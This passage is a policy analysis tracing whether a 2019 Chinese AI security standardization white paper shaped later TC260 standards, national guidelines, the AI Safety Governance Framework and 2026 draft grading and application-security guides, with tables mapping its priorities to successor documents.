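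The 2023 edition reduced the seven groups of recommendations to three: improving the system of standards, studying the foundations, and quickly issuing the standards that industry needs. It also reduced the framework to a one-sentence list of five of the original parts. The list omits the separate part for data, algorithms and models, although many of the standards that the group wanted next were about data.

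### Standards nearly finished or urgently needed

By May 2023, China still had no published national standard for the security of AI itself. TC260 listed four AI security standards from various Chinese bodies, and the only published one came from an industry association. Work on a separate list of 29 related standards and projects was much more advanced, but more than two-thirds of them concerned biometrics, such as face, voice and gait recognition.

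The specification for assessing machine-learning algorithms was closest to completion. It contains security requirements for each stage of an algorithm's life and for services that use the algorithm, and methods for checking whether those requirements are met. China's first national standard for AI security was therefore going to be largely about assessment, the part of the framework that none of the seven priorities of 2019 covered.

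A security framework for AI computing platforms came next. It covers the platforms' security functions and the interfaces they offer to other software. TC260 opened a public consultation on it on 15 May 2023, according to the law firm Akin's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). Xu reported that by November the drafters were preparing a version for review.

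The working group also identified a need for agreed definitions and measures of attributes such as reliability and fairness, protection for the data that users enter, guidance on defending AI services against attack, and general security assessments. It named four standards for faster work:

- security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning generative AI;
- security of manual labelling for generative AI;
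- security of "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or altered media;
- security requirements for automated decisions based on personal information.

Two of the four standards proposed in 2023 extend the 2019 priorities on datasets and labelling to a new technology. The reason for urgency had changed. In 2019 the working group wanted security incidents to drive the work, whereas in 2023 it presented the four standards as support for regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published the generative AI rules only in April, and they were still a draft.

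Despite the urgency, the procedure was slow. In November 2023, Xu said that drafts for comment were still being prepared for the standards on training data and labelling. China issued the final training-data standard in April 2025, according to a note in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of an earlier draft.

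## Did it shape the AI safety standards that followed?

A citation in a later document would be the clearest sign of influence. The 2023 edition cites the white paper, but the same working group wrote both. The rest of the evidence is that later documents share wording, subjects and authors with the white paper, which could be because they drew on the same source.

### The national guidelines of 2020 and 2024

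The closest match to the white paper's framework is the security section of the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020), a plan for all of China's AI standards issued jointly with four other government departments. The section's six categories are the six parts of the framework, in the same order. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), an updated plan from the industry ministry and three other departments, keeps all six categories.

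| Part in 2019 | Contents in 2020 | Heading in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Same three items | Basic safety and security |
| Data, algorithms and models | Same three items | Data, algorithm and model safety and security |
| Technology and systems | Same four items | Network technology and system security |
| Management and services | Same four items | Safety and security management and services |
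| Testing and evaluation | Adds data security and service platforms | Safety and security testing and evaluation |
| Products and applications | Omits driverless cars | Product and application safety and security |

The 2020 guidelines also identify standards for early work, including all seven of the white paper's priorities. The same company translated both documents, which explains some of the matching English wording but not why the same items appear in the same order. One of the changes fixed a flaw in the white paper's framework by adding the missing tests of dataset security.

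The 2024 plan keeps the white paper's headings and adds two categories, safety labelling and content identifiers. It also moves robustness, fairness and explainability, which the white paper had treated as part of security, into a separate group of standards on governance.

Neither plan mentions the white paper in its main text. MIIT oversees CESI, the white paper's first-listed author. TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration and also sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. All three agencies helped issue both plans. The plans may match the white paper because officials copied from it, or because the plans and the white paper both draw on the research project that TC260 began in 2018.

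The working group's framework became government policy within a year, but it is less clear that publishing it as a white paper made any difference.

### What happened to the seven priorities

The numbers below come from the reference list in TC260's draft practice guide on AI application security, dated January 2026. (The guide's main text mistakenly gives the annotation standard the number of the training-data standard.)

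| Priority in 2019 | Closest later document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reference framework | None found | No successor |
| Dataset security | GB/T 45652-2025, on training data for generative AI | Published April 2025 |
| Data labelling | GB/T 45674-2025, on data annotation for generative AI | Published 2025 |
| Trustworthy machine-learning models | GB/T 42888-2023, on assessing machine-learning algorithms | Published 2023 |
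| Open-source frameworks | None found | No successor |
| Guide to securing applications | Practice guide, general principles | Draft for comment, January 2026 |
| Capabilities of service providers | None found | No successor |

Four of the seven priorities have a plausible successor, but none of the successors is an exact match. The two data standards cover only generative AI, whereas the working group wanted standards for AI datasets in general. The algorithm standard is about assessment, and the application guide has less formal standing than a national standard.

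The algorithm standard is the most likely to have grown out of the 2019 edition. Its plan number, which TC260 gave in the 2023 edition, begins with 2021, so the project seems to have started about two years after the 2019 edition and well before China had rules on generative AI.

The security guide for AI applications took much longer. TC260 was already studying such guidance in 2019, but a draft with almost the same title didn't appear until more than six years later. The draft covers seven stages, from planning to retirement. At the design stage, for example, developers should check data sources for poisoning and have several people label the same data to reduce the effect of one person's bias.

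The draft guide also covers some of the missing subjects. Its appendices describe the stages of an AI application and four roles (data provider, builder, operator and user), which would be part of a reference framework. It tells developers to audit open-source frameworks for vulnerabilities. It also refers to a national standard for assessing how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are, but doesn't give the standard's number. That standard could eventually meet the seventh priority.

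Some later work covers parts of the 2019 framework that were not priorities. A separate framework for AI computing platforms, still a draft in 2023, became GB/T 45958-2025. A 2026 practice guide covers the security of AI accelerator chips, which the white paper had included under computing facilities. The working group had also recommended turning ethical principles into standards, and in January 2021 TC260 issued a practice guide on ethical risks. SESEC described that guide as a sign that China had begun to take ethical risks seriously in its standards, after concentrating on technology and industrial uses.

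### Standards written to support regulations

The case that the white paper strongly influenced later standards is weaker when those standards are compared with China's regulations. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued interim measures on generative AI. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches individual standards to articles of these measures. Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources of training data, and the training-data standard supports this requirement. Article 8 requires clear rules for annotation, which the annotation standard covers.

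The 2019 priority list has no counterpart to GB/T 45654-2025, the basic safety requirements for generative AI services. That standard supports the filing rules in Article 17, which apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The list also has no counterpart to GB 45438-2025, which sets out how to label AI-generated content and is the only mandatory standard in the draft guide's reference list.

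The timing also suggests that the regulations prompted the standards, although the working group had identified the right subjects in 2019. TC260 published no general security standard for AI datasets or labelling in the almost four years between the white paper and the interim measures. (China issued a standard on annotation procedures for machine learning in May 2023, but it was not a security standard.) The training-data standard came out within 21 months after the measures appeared.

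The one documented link is that the 2023 edition had called for both data standards under almost the same titles, though in support of the regulations. The white papers may have helped define the standards' subjects, and the regulator then set the deadline.

### The 2025 plan for AI security standards

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for a whole system of AI security standards, which was also the white paper's aim in 2019. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) traces the plan to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a government statement from October 2023, and to TC260's own AI Safety Governance Framework, but does not mention the white paper. An annex to the plan shows which of the framework's risks each standard addresses.

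The plan's categories still resemble those in a 2025 draft framework. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists foundational, management, key technical, testing, and product and application standards, which correspond to the five parts that remained in the 2023 edition. This is weaker evidence of influence than the match with the 2020 guidelines, because many standards bodies would choose such broad headings. SESEC had also described a slightly different set a month earlier, with a category for "foundational support" and none for testing.

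The plan's proposed scope goes well beyond the white paper's. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the plan maps 24 current and future standards and indicates that TC260 will develop others on loss of control, the safety of AI agents and "safety alignment". One proposal is a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

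### From the 2019 risks to the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people use it. The inherent risks concern models and algorithms, data, and systems. These categories are close to the white paper's list of AI assets, with "systems" in place of infrastructure. The risks from use concern networks, the physical world, cognition and ethics.

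Version 2.0, from September 2025, also defines data poisoning and adversarial attacks, both of which the white paper had described. But researchers around the world were studying these attacks before 2019, so their presence in a later Chinese document is weak evidence that they came from the white paper. The draft guide of January 2026 takes its definitions of both attacks from version 2.0 and its definition of an adversarial example from an international technical report. The guide does not list either edition of the white paper in its references.

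Sheehan and Singer say a broad coalition produced version 2.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260 released it with CNCERT-CC, the country's computer emergency response centre, and the acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly a plan for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, although it has an official English translation and was partly meant to promote international cooperation. They also see it as a response to recent developments in AI, especially the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models.

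Version 2.0 raises several concerns that are missing from the 2019 risk map. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggests that developers exclude sensitive material from training data. The white paper discussed weapons that choose their own targets, but not AI as a source of knowledge about weapons. On open source, the white paper warned about bugs in software frameworks. Version 2.0 adds that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones.

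The largest change concerns loss of control. Version 2.0 says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Version 1.0 seems to have covered this risk already, because Concordia AI found a commentary that discussed version 1.0's provisions on loss of human control. China Briefing (2026), a publication for foreign investors, therefore seems to be wrong in saying that version 2.0 added the risk to TC260's list.

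The draft guide of January 2026 turns the idea into instructions. Organisations should plan ways to take over an AI system with one click, return to an earlier version or shut it down in an emergency. Systems that work near people need a stop control that is easy to use by hand. Like the white paper, the guide has a people-centred principle, but here it means that humans keep ultimate control. The 2019 principle was about well-being, dignity and rights.

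Version 2.0 has a third group, "derivative" risks, for the wider consequences of using AI. It warns of falling demand for traditional labour and of emotional dependence on AI systems that act like people. The 2019 white paper had already raised job losses and reliance on companion robots. The 2023 edition left both subjects out, and version 2.0 covers them again in more detail. Their inclusion may reflect the influence of the 2019 white paper, but both worries were common enough by 2025 to have come from elsewhere.

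### The people who wrote the documents

The author lists are some evidence of continuity. CESI is listed first on both editions of the white paper and on the January 2026 draft guide, and Huawei, Alibaba and Ant contributed to all three. *China Seeks Public Input on AI Safety Standards Draft* (Werner, 2025) also says CESI led work on the 2025 plan, though this is a short post on an AI auditing company's website.

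The individual contributors overlap less. The 2023 edition lists 42 authors, ten of whose names match the 2019 list. The 2026 guide lists 51 main drafters, only three of whose names match: Peng Juntao, Luo Hongwei and Wu Zijian. The available 2019 list is in the Latin alphabet, in which different Chinese names can look the same, so a few of these matches may be coincidences.

Peng Juntao is the only name on all three lists. It is written with the same Chinese characters in the 2023 and 2026 lists, and in November 2025 a World Internet Conference standards plan listed someone of that name under Alibaba. Alibaba companies contributed to all three documents, so the name probably refers to the same person each time.

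The 2026 guide is more closely connected to the second edition of the white paper than to the first. The guide's first three drafters, Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, are all listed as authors in the 2023 edition, but none is listed in the 2019 edition. Knowledge of the white papers could easily have passed from one group to the next, but the lists don't show which ideas were passed on. They also support another explanation, that the documents are alike because the same institutions kept writing them.

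### Does the 2026 grading standard supply the missing ranking?

The 2019 risk map did not rank dangers by importance. A draft standard that TC260 released on 15 July 2026 comes closer to doing so. Mok (2026) gives its English title as *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The draft applies to developers and operators of AI applications.

China Briefing describes a two-step method. The first step is to classify the application by its setting, its task, and how capable and autonomous it is. An appendix lists possible risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The second is to judge how likely each risk is and how serious its effects would be. The result is one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and the overall grade is the strictest level that applies.

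Suppose a hospital uses AI to help doctors read scans. The setting is healthcare and the task is decision support. If a missed tumour counts as a major risk and every other risk is low, the whole application would be graded as major. Under the January draft guide, which already lists the same five levels, every organisation that builds or runs the application should have security capabilities at least as high as the application's risk level, so the hospital might have to find a supplier with stronger security capabilities.

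TC260 is also preparing guides for particular industries. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that a draft for healthcare keeps physicians as the decision-makers. A hospital can check its compliance with this rule more easily than with the white paper's general principle that AI should serve human well-being. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026) reports that a separate draft on ethics lists weakened human control as one of five main risks.

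The grading standard was still a draft when TC260 released it in July, and the deadline for comments is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give 13 September 2027, but the year is probably a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release. TC260 also allowed much less than 14 months for comments on other recent drafts. Digital Policy Alert gives a deadline of 12 August for a practice guide on how AI agents interact, which was released on 29 July. China Briefing instead takes the 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of comments from industry.

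The draft provides a method for ranking applications, which the white paper lacked. It also resembles the catalogue of highly dangerous risks that the working group proposed in 2019, because it combines a list of risks with levels of severity. But it does not rank the risks themselves across the economy. A standards committee could use it to decide that a medical system needs more care than a shopping assistant, but not to decide whether to write a standard on data poisoning before one on bias.

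The origins of the draft grading standard are better documented than those of most of the other standards. Version 2.0 of the Governance Framework introduced a grading system based on an application's intelligence, purpose and scale. Ten days later, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the system into a formal standard. The white paper had recommended something similar six years earlier, but the draft's direct source is the Governance Framework.
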